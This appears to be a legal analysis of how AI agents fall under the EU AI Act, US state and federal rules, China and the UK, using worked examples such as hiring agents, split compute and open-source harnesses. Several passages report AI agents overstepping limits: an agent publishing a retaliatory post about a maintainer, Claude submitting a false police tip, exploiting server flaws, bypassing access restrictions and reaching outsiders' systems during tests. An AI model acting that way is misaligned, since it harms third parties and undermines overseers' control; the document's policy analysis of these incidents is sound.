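Applying the list to real products has been difficult. In March 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies used. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and it couldn't decide about the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These figures are a poor guide to how many systems are high-risk today, because the Act's text and the products have changed since then. Still, most of those systems had a fairly definite job, which made them easier to classify than an agent that takes any task.

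### An agent whose user picks the task

Suppose a company in Lyon sells an office agent that, according to its website, can do "anything you do at a screen". A customer uses the same agent to book trains and to rank job applicants. Annex III covers ranking applicants but not booking trains.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this agent was high-risk before the manager opened it. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service that forbids using the agent for hiring is not enough if the website shows it sorting CVs.

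The Lyon company could comply with the high-risk rules for every listed use it leaves open, which might mean managing the risks of exam marking and asylum decisions as well as hiring. Or it could exclude the listed uses in all its material. Most providers will surely prefer to exclude them, because that requires little more than careful wording. The draft says limits should be clear, concrete and coherent, but this passage doesn't require the agent to refuse excluded tasks. On a literal reading, an agent could rank applicants for anyone who asked and stay outside the high-risk class, if all the provider's material said it was not for hiring. An inspector could upload a few CVs to show that the agent does rank applicants, but the draft doesn't make that test decisive.

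If the office manager ranks applicants despite the exclusion, the provider's duties may pass to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The customer would then have to document and test a product whose model it can't inspect. Whether a single instruction typed by an employee "modifies" a system's purpose is uncertain. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer the question.

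A court might also reject the Commission's treatment of general-purpose agents. The Act ties intended purpose to what the provider specifies, and it has another term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A provider that never mentioned hiring could argue that the Commission has turned a foreseeable use into an intended one. The Commission would reply that "anything" includes hiring, which is convincing against the Lyon company's slogan but weaker against a provider that only lists features, such as reading files and filling in forms.

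The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the guidelines still appear to be a draft.

Systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules apply will generally remain exempt until their design changes significantly. If replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant change, most agents will lose the exemption within months, because providers replace models often. If it doesn't, a provider could keep selling an increasingly capable agent under an exemption dating from 2027.

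A list of purposes also leaves out agents whose danger comes mainly from their permissions. In Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents, a recruitment agent is always high-risk. An accounting agent that triggers payments is high-risk only if it assesses people's creditworthiness, and a coding agent that can put software onto a company's servers is not high-risk. The Replit agent that deleted a live database would therefore probably not count as high-risk.

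Similarly, under the draft's credit examples, an agent that helps decide a €500 loan to a student is high-risk, while one that decides a €5 million loan to a company is not, as long as it doesn't evaluate any individual's finances. This is sensible in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, but it makes the high-risk class a poor measure of how much money an agent can lose.

### Several linked agents as one system

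A provider might try to leave the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose the hotel group uses four agents for hiring. The first extracts qualifications from CVs, the second scores the applicants, the third writes to them, and the fourth books interviews in the manager's calendar. Taken separately, all but the scoring agent look procedural or preparatory.

In its draft, the European Commission assesses several AI systems as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. The exemptions for single parts then no longer apply. The Commission explicitly includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if the linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose.

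The extracting agent is therefore part of the high-risk system, because the scoring agent relies on it. If the extracting agent fails to recognise a Polish diploma, the applicant gets a lower score. The calendar agent can probably stay outside the system. Components remain exempt when they are "genuinely separable" and don't feed the decision, and a program that books times for the remaining applicants could book any other kind of appointment. The third agent is separable if it only sends out letters. If it also sets a 48-hour deadline that eliminates 22 people, it has influenced who gets the job.

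This rule works better for agents than a definition that requires several agents, such as the OECD's description of agentic AI, because splitting or merging the software doesn't change the result. An authority only has to prove that one part's output reaches the decision, which the harness's records should show. The rule is harder to apply when nobody planned the combination. If the Lyon company's office agent finds a CV-scoring service on the web and uses it unprompted, an authority would struggle to show that anyone intended the combination for hiring.

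### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act mostly don't depend on a system's purpose class. A system doesn't need to be high-risk to fall under them. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI.

The July 2026 guidelines on Article 50 devote a long paragraph to agents that interact with people, and another to whether agents' actions need a machine-readable mark. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) correctly reports that the guidelines have specific wording on agents, but Nair's *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks* (2026) says that none of the Commission's documents mentions them.

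The European Commission sets four conditions for the duty: the system must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and a natural person must be on the other side. The Slovenian regulator AKOS uses the same four. If a woman in Lisbon tells her agent to email a private landlord she has never met and ask for a viewing, the agent meets all four, since the landlord can reply and the agent can answer.

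The duty falls on the agent's developer. The woman's private use exempts her from a deployer's duties but does not exempt the developer, who cannot know in advance whom the agent will contact. The Commission therefore requires the developer to design the agent so that it discloses that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. A label at the top of the email is enough, but a line in the terms of use, hidden metadata or a signature that just reads "assistant" is not. The exception for cases where the AI is obvious wouldn't apply, because the Commission limits it to situations that leave almost no doubt, and a well-written email leaves plenty of doubt about whether a person wrote it.

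According to the Commission, the agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. That would let the landlord check whether the woman exists. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A developer that labelled its agent's emails as coming from an AI but left out the customer's name could plausibly argue that it had complied with the Act.

If the agent only drafts the email and the woman reads it and sends it herself, the landlord is corresponding with her, so no disclosure is necessary. As with the laws on automated decisions, human review takes the exchange out of scope. To prevent abuse, the Commission adds that the possibility of review isn't enough. A person must have properly reviewed the message and sent it as the main correspondent. If she sends two hundred such emails with one click, a regulator could say that she reviewed none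 of them, but it would need her agent's logs to prove it.

The second case is an agent that deals only with other software. A wholesaler's purchasing agent might query suppliers' systems every night, compare prices and place orders without messaging anyone outside the firm. The European Commission excludes calls between machines from Article 50 when the outputs are not meant to reach people. The suppliers' staff therefore have no right under that article to know that an AI agent placed the order, even if the agent spends €2 million a month.

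Under the guidelines, however, an agent should tell its own users, the people who instruct it, that it is an AI system. It should do so at steps such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on the output of other AI systems. The wholesaler's purchasing manager should therefore see that the agent is an AI system when it asks for a bigger budget. If the agent is an internal tool for trained staff who know what it is, the developer can probably rely on the exception for obvious cases, and then the agent has no disclosure duty to anyone.

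An agent can move from one case to the other without the developer noticing. For example, a supplier may retire its ordering software and have a clerk read the incoming orders. The agent would then be writing to a person, and whether the developer is at fault depends on how likely this change was when the developer designed the agent.

The guidelines are also unclear about agents that work behind other agents. If a stock-checking agent sends figures to a sales agent, which passes them on to a customer, the exclusion for calls between machines seems to apply to the stock-checking agent. But the Commission also counts agents that can interact with "other AI agents that directly interact with the natural persons". The sensible reading is that one clear disclosure by the sales agent is enough, though the Commission doesn't confirm this.

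### Which of an agent's outputs need a mark

Besides the visible label, the landlord's email needs the machine-readable mark that Article 50 requires on synthetic content, because the agent generated the text and a person will read it. Under the European Commission's July guidelines, an agent's intermediate reasoning is not synthetic content, and neither is a web request or browser action that no person is meant to see directly. Messages between agents are also exempt if no person sees them. This contradicts Alan Chan's argument that the mark should extend to an agent's web requests and browser actions. A social network therefore probably can't rely on a mark to show that an agent, rather than a person, liked a post.

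Source code is also exempt, even when it contains comments in plain English, so most of what a coding agent produces needs no mark. The Commission says the duty to inform covers coding agents that interact directly with people, but not coding chatbots that only professional developers can use, because it is obvious to those users that they are dealing with AI.

A provider that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower figure. The fines are for breaching the Act, not the guidelines. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all translations existed. By 5 November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency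 obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered every official EU language except Romanian.

### What the European standards cover

The Act describes the duties for high-risk systems in general terms, and CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to fill in the details. Nannini and colleagues set out the main ones.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
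| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity |
| prEN 18283 | Bias |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have finished only the standard on quality management. They published it in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service keeps up to date. That standard covers how the provider organises its work, so it is the one least likely to settle how an agent should behave.

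Two of the unfinished standards matter most for agents. The draft on risk management requires providers to take a system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account. The cybersecurity draft raises the question of where to enforce an agent's permissions, and Nannini and colleagues argue that this should happen outside the language model. A customer may get the returns agent's model to ignore a £50 refund limit that is only an instruction, but the customer's emails cannot override a harness that rejects every request above £50.

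Standards may be less effective for agents that change during use. An agent that accumulates memories may treat customers differently in June than it did in January, and that change could eventually count as a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also cite the think tank The Future Society, which expects the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

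All seven standards concern high-risk systems, so they don't cover the shop's returns agent, the Lisbon flat-hunter or the Replit coding agent. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The European Parliament points out that the code cannot give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

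### Thresholds for the most powerful models

Rules that depend on a model's power apply to the developer whatever the model is later used for, so they do not depend on predicting what users will do. Most legislators have chosen to measure power by the amount of computation used in training.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ individual calculations, such as multiplications. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may try to rebut the presumption. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

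The European Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, and the features of an agent can count in that decision. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and the Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. The voluntary code of practice likewise asks developers of these models to consider agentic use when they assess risks. The Commission may also change the threshold without new legislation.

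California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly usable model whose training, including later fine-tuning by its developer, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act's catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder or theft if a human did it. A covered developer must therefore consider agents, but the act does not cover a smaller model that does these things.

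New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments based on SB 53, including the same $500 million revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and applies from January 2027. The bill that first passed, in June 2025, also covered some models below the computing threshold if developers made them by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. That clause addressed a weakness of relying on a computing threshold, because a distilled model can have much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation.

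Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for direct tests of a model's abilities. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that its section on these models creates no power to require licences.

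| Rule | What brings a model in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Binding |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Binding |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California | Binding from January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Results above a classified threshold in cyber tests | Voluntary |

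A test of ability tracks danger more closely than a count of operations does, and a distilled model isn't exempt just because it took little compute to train. But nobody outside the scheme can check where the threshold is. The result may also depend on the harness, because a model often does better at hacking when it has good tools and many attempts. The order doesn't specify which harness testers should use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has not always relied on voluntary participation.

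The order uses the words "AI agents" once, in its instruction to prosecute people who use AI for hacking, and doesn't define them. The missing definition matters little, because agents are one example of a way to break into computers, and the crime is the same if the hacker uses a program that isn't an agent.

### An agent built from three smaller models

Suppose a start-up sells an agent that maintains company networks. One model plans the work, a second writes code, and a third reads screenshots and operates the browser. Each model comes from a different developer.

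Engineers often estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learned from), then by six. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process the token and four more to correct the model afterwards.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
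| Planner | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Coder | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Browser model | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | | 17.1 × 10²⁴ |

The total is 1.71 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU's threshold. But the Act counts each model's operations separately, and none of the three reaches 10²⁵, so the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply to any of them. The model rules therefore don't require anyone to test the combination for dangerous abilities. In California and New York, even the total would be about a sixth of the threshold. The draft rule that treats linked agents as one system doesn't change this, because it concerns high-risk purposes and there is no equivalent rule for adding up computation.

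Some of the EU's model rules still apply. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission used 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model which generates language is general-purpose, and all three models are far above that. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give the start-up enough information to understand the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The start-up probably doesn't become a model provider by fine-tuning the planner. Under the same guidelines, the fine-tuning would normally have to use more than a third of the original computation, here 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a typical run uses far less.

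The Commission could designate the planner as a model with systemic risk because of its autonomy and the tools it can use. That would place the duties on the planner's developer, who may not know which tools the start-up has connected. The developer could test the planner with its own tools, but could test the finished agent only if the start-up shared it.

Adding up the training operations of all the models would be a poor remedy. Combining three mediocre models doesn't produce an excellent one, and the sum would rise if the start-up added a harmless translation model. The sum would stay the same if the agent ran two hundred copies of the planner in parallel, since copying a model takes no further training. The computation that an agent uses while working doesn't count towards any of these thresholds either, although it can make the agent considerably more capable. A regulator would have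 to test the assembled product, with its tools connected and its usual permissions, to find out what this agent could do to a network.

If the start-up replaced the planner with a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the EU's systemic-risk duties, including the duty to assess and reduce those risks, would apply to that model's developer. The start-up's own duties would stay the same, even if the new agent could break into networks that the old one could not.

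## Agents with no provider, no deployer or no market

Most of the duties described so far assume an identifiable party, like the start-up in the last example, because the law attaches them to the role of provider, deployer, employer or large developer. An agent can therefore meet every technical element of a definition and still leave an authority with nobody to hold to the duties. The law firm Steptoe similarly notes that liability rules traditionally assume clearly defined roles.

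### Two roles and four exclusions

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is an individual, company or public body that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider may have someone else develop the system and may offer it for free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity.

Under both definitions, a system has no provider or deployer until somebody releases it or starts using it, however capable it is. "Putting into service" includes a company's first use of a system it built for itself, so a firm in the EU that makes an agent for its own staff can be both provider and deployer. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity, which many volunteers would deny doing.

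The Act also has exclusions that can remove a system or person from its scope.

| Exclusion | What it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | Any other use |
| Work before release | Research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service | Testing in real-world conditions |
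| Personal use | The duties of a deployer, for individuals engaged in purely personal, non-professional activity | The duties of a provider |
| Open source | AI systems under free and open-source licences | High-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties under Article 50 |

The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the open-source exclusion "surprisingly limited", and the consultancy inno3 reaches a similar view in *Open Source and AI*. An open-source agent that emails people or comments on their work normally falls under Article 50, so its licence doesn't take it outside the Act. One that only tidies the files on its owner's disk might stay outside.

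### A hobbyist's agent and a stranger

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free library programmers use to draw charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the request because an AI had clearly written it. The agent, named MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

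The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free harness that people install on their own devices and connect to a model of their choice. According to the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, earlier tools for building agents required users to write code, but OpenClaw required only a WhatsApp message. The person responsible for an agent may now be almost anyone with a phone.

Shambaugh describes what happened to him in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The activity log for the agent's account showed it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published its post about him, about 1,100 words long, eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but he couldn't tell whether its operator had told it to retaliate against people who got in its way. Nobody had claimed the agent at that point.

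The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the operator's personal files. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after it published the post.

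Suppose the operator had lived in Ghent and the agent had published the post in September 2026, after the AI Act's transparency duties began. The agent is plainly an AI system, but its provider is much harder to identify.

The companies that supply the models are model providers, but none of them assembled this agent. OpenClaw's developers wrote the harness, which doesn't infer anything without a model connected. They could argue that they distribute ordinary software, without any commercial activity.

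The remaining party is the operator, an individual who has no duties as a deployer if the activity was purely personal. But the operator also chose the models, set up the accounts, wrote the instructions and put the finished agent to use under a name of its own. On a literal reading, that makes the operator a provider, and the personal-use exclusion doesn't mention providers. A court might hesitate to treat a hobbyist who filled in some settings as a manufacturer. An authority would reply that the legislators exempted individuals as deployers and could easily have exempted them as providers too.

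The activity was also probably not purely personal. The GDPR has a similar exemption for household activities. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU Court of Justice refused to apply an earlier version of that exemption to a woman who published information about her colleagues on an open website. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the operator in Ghent would be a deployer as well.

Winning either argument would achieve little, because the main duty would be to design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI. Shambaugh already knew that, but he didn't know who was operating the agent. The Commission's transparency guidelines would have an agent disclose on whose behalf it acts, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to follow them.

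Defamation and data protection law fit this case better, because they depend on what someone published about a named person, not on who released the software. California's AB 316 would also stop a defendant there from blaming the agent's autonomy. But all of these laws require a defendant, and Shambaugh could not have served court papers on a GitHub account.

He calls for rules on identifying AI agents, operator liability and tracing ownership, and for platforms to have a duty to enforce them. The platforms would probably matter most, because GitHub can see an account's activity and suspend it, while a regulator would have to find one person among a very large number of OpenClaw users. Asking the model's developer for records would not always work either, since, as The Shamblog points out, open-source models can run on people's own computers, outside the control of the big AI companies. Tracing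 owners would also mean some loss of anonymity. Many people contribute to free software under pseudonyms, and a platform that wanted an owner's name only for agents would first have to work out which accounts were agents.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A business that buys an agent usually starts out as its deployer. Suppose the online shop buys its returns assistant from the Berlin vendor, connects it to the staff records and raises the refund limit from £50 to £5,000. The agent can now do much more damage, but the shop is probably still only a deployer.

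This is because of how the Act transfers the provider's role. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists three ways another business can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on one, substantially modify one that remains high-risk, or change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. In all three cases the resulting system must be high-risk, and handling refunds isn't a high-risk use. The shop might still become a provider under the general definition if it rebuilt so much of the assistant that it had developed a new system, but the Act doesn't specify how much rebuilding that takes.

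The hotel group's hiring agent is high-risk, so its position is different. Suppose the hotel buys the agent from a vendor in 2028, then connects it to a tool that reads applicants' social media posts and lets it send rejections without the manager's approval.

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

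If the vendor never considered social media, the new tool very probably qualifies, because the agent now relies on data that nobody has checked for accuracy or bias. Removing the manager's approval of rejections gives the agent no new ability, since it could already write emails. But human oversight is one of the requirements, so the removal probably affects compliance if the vendor assessed the agent on the assumption that a manager would approve each rejection. If the vendor assessed the agent with and without approval, the hotel has only chosen one of the settings already assessed.

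An authority would therefore need the vendor's assessment as well as the hotel's settings. The test also gives vendors a reason to foresee as little as possible. A vendor could sell an agent that accepts any tool but assess it only with a calendar and an email account. Connecting any other tool might then make the customer the provider, with duties that few hotels could carry out.

The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and hand over the necessary information, but it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A customer who uses the Lyon company's office agent for hiring despite such a ban could therefore take on a provider's duties without any right under Article 25 to the documents needed to fulfil them.

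The Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, in addition to the planned guidelines on Article 25, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

### Behaviour that drifts in use

The hotel's agent may also change without anyone altering its settings. Over six months, the manager turns down several applicants with career gaps. The agent stores a note about this in its memory and starts giving low scores to parents returning to work.

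Under the Act, a change that the system learns is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and covered it in the initial assessment. A vendor could plan for an agent that learns which interview times suit the manager, but it is unlikely to have planned for one that learns to give parents lower scores. That change affects the system's compliance on bias. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't require anyone to intend the change, so this drift seems to meet it.

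It is less clear who made the modification. Article 25 transfers the provider's role to a business that makes one, but the manager only did his job, using a memory function that the vendor had designed. The vendor would argue that the agent's preference came from the hotel's own decisions. The better view is that the vendor remains the provider, because it could have limited what the agent stores. Otherwise a customer could become the provider just by using the product as instructed.

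Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An inspector could compare this inventory with what the agent does a year later and would immediately see a new social media tool. The comparison would not reveal a new preference about career gaps, because the agent would still be reading the same CVs and sending the same kinds of email. To detect such a change, the vendor would have to run the same set of invented applications through the agent every few months and compare the scores.

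Coding agents can also extend themselves. An agent that can run code can write a small program, save it and reuse it later, which gives the agent a tool that no person added. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

A similar gap exists for models when a company fine-tunes one too lightly to become the provider of the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must then ensure that the modification complies. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its old customer emails and the model becomes much more likely to promise refunds. The developer's documentation describes only the original model, and the developer may never learn of the change. The company has no clear duty to document the change either.

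### A false tip from inside an AI company

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through randomly selected web pages, inventing an example task for each page and performing it. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a murder. The submission was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

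Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses further cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, which seems right for a tip that nobody read, but the police might have spent days on it if the form had gone straight to a detective.

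The agent in Philadelphia would meet most of the technical definitions. It is an AI system under the EU's definition. It also fits how the AI centre at the US standards agency describes an agent system, because it combined a generative model with software that let it act on websites. It very probably has all five capabilities on China's list, if a record of the current task counts as memory. California's SB 1106 would also have covered it. But most of the duties begin when someone sells an agent or offers it to customers, and nobody had done either with this one.

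**European Union.** If the form had belonged to the police in Lisbon, the AI Act could apply to Anthropic, even though the company is in San Francisco. Anthropic would probably rely on the exclusion for work before release. It had been selling the model, Haiku 4.5, since October 2025, so the model was past that stage. But the exclusion also covers systems, and Anthropic could argue that this system, the model plus a harness that invents tasks, had never left the company.

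The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Lisbon police might argue that using a live police website counts as such testing. However, the Act defines the term narrowly, as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An exercise in performing random tasks on web pages has a different aim. On that reading, the exercise stays within the exclusion, while a company that took its agent outside the laboratory to check compliance would lose it. A court might well look for a way to avoid this odd result.

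Even then, few duties would apply, because the agent had no high-risk purpose and a one-way form may not count as direct interaction with a person.

An agent that a company's staff use every day is in service for the company's own use, so it is no longer at the research stage. Recital 97 also treats a developer's own model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system and releases that system or puts it into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products is arguably essential to them. One that only runs experiments for the next model may fall within the exception, and lawyers have not settled how far the Act reaches such uses.

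The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes somewhat further. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Their report to the AI Office on each model must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. But the report is tied to the model's release, so a company may never have to file one for a model it keeps for itself. The risks the code covers, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, are also far more serious than a false tip.

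California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

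These duties wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the tip. Haiku is the smallest of its models and may fall below the compute threshold. Even if it doesn't, developers must report only incidents that involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The tip was false and landed in a spam folder, and it involved none of these harms or risks.

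Pennsylvania makes it a crime for a person to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that he has none. This describes Claude's act quite well, but a prosecutor would need a person with that knowledge, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the form when Claude submitted it.

**China and the United Kingdom.** If a Chinese company's internal agent did the same, it would fit the description in the May 2026 Opinions, but they would impose no duty on the company. The binding measures on generative AI services exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The trial guideline on ethics review might apply, because it covers activities as well as products, but filling in web forms would hardly count as a safety-critical decision.

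In Britain, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum defines AI agents as a kind of "service", which poorly describes an internal experiment. Data protection law would be more useful because it applies to the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data, even if they have released nothing. If a British company's agent had named a living person as a suspect during a test, the Information Commissioner's Office could ask the company why it was processing false information about that person.

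### The case for the exclusions and the case against

The argument for excluding research is strongest for testing that uncovers bad behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. If the institute had needed a full compliance file before each run, it might have run fewer tests, and the public might have learned less about the model.

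The same nine runs are also evidence against a broad exclusion, because the people and organisations affected had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Whether the model was on the market made no difference to the organisations it broke into.

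An exclusion also leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own searches to learn about incidents. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. That scan missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few victims could have discovered the incidents themselves, and a regulator with no right to the records would have been little more able to do so.

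The argument for exempting small developers is that compliance would take too much work. A volunteer who writes part of a harness can't test every model that users might connect to it, and may stop publishing the code if the law requires such testing. Other programmers would then be unable to inspect and repair it. The counterargument is that an agent that is free to use can harm a stranger as badly as an expensive one, and OpenClaw shows how quickly volunteers' software can spread. Placing the duties on the person who runs the agent would answer much of that objection, since that person sets the goal and the permissions and can switch the agent off. In Shambaugh's case, however, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

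The research exclusion is hardest to justify when a large company connects an agent to the live internet, because the company can afford to keep logs and block the agent from submitting forms. A legislature could therefore end the exclusion when a test can change something on an outsider's computer, which would leave experiments on a closed network exempt. An inspector could check this from network settings and logs, without having to decide whether the agent was a product. The rule would need careful wording, because even loading a web page leaves a trace on someone else's server, but submitting a form to the police would clearly be regulated. A duty to tell affected people within a few days would cost much less than approval in advance, and in Philadelphia it would have replaced a wait of almost twelve weeks.

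## One agent followed through the EU, the US, China and the UK

A lamp shop with nine employees subscribes to a general-purpose agent from a San Francisco company, which advertises that the agent can do any office job. In the week of 7 December 2026, the shop's owner gives the agent four tasks.

- On Monday it starts answering customers in the shop's online chat.
- On Tuesday it orders 40 desk lamps through a wholesaler's website and pays with the owner's card.
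- On Wednesday it ranks 60 applicants for a sales job and rejects 55 of them. The owner interviews the other five.
- On Friday, after hearing that the wholesaler leaks customer data, she asks the agent to test the wholesaler's website for security weaknesses. It tries common passwords on the login page, and one of them works.

Nobody checks the agent's work before it takes effect. The shop could be in Turin, Sacramento, Denver, Hangzhou or Leeds. Hangzhou is the least realistic, because the leading American developers don't offer their models in China.

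The table shows the main rule for each task and place, with the US split into federal law, California and Colorado. "None" means the rule uses no special term for AI or automated software.

| Task and place | Term that applies | Duty, and who bears it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, EU | AI system | The US company must design the agent to disclose that it is AI | August 2026 |
| Customers, US federal | None | The shop must not deceive customers | 1938 |
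| Customers, California | Bot | The shop must not hide that it uses a bot in order to deceive buyers | July 2019 |
| Customers, Colorado | Conversational AI service, perhaps | The operator must disclose that the service is AI. Unsettled whether this agent counts | January 2027 |
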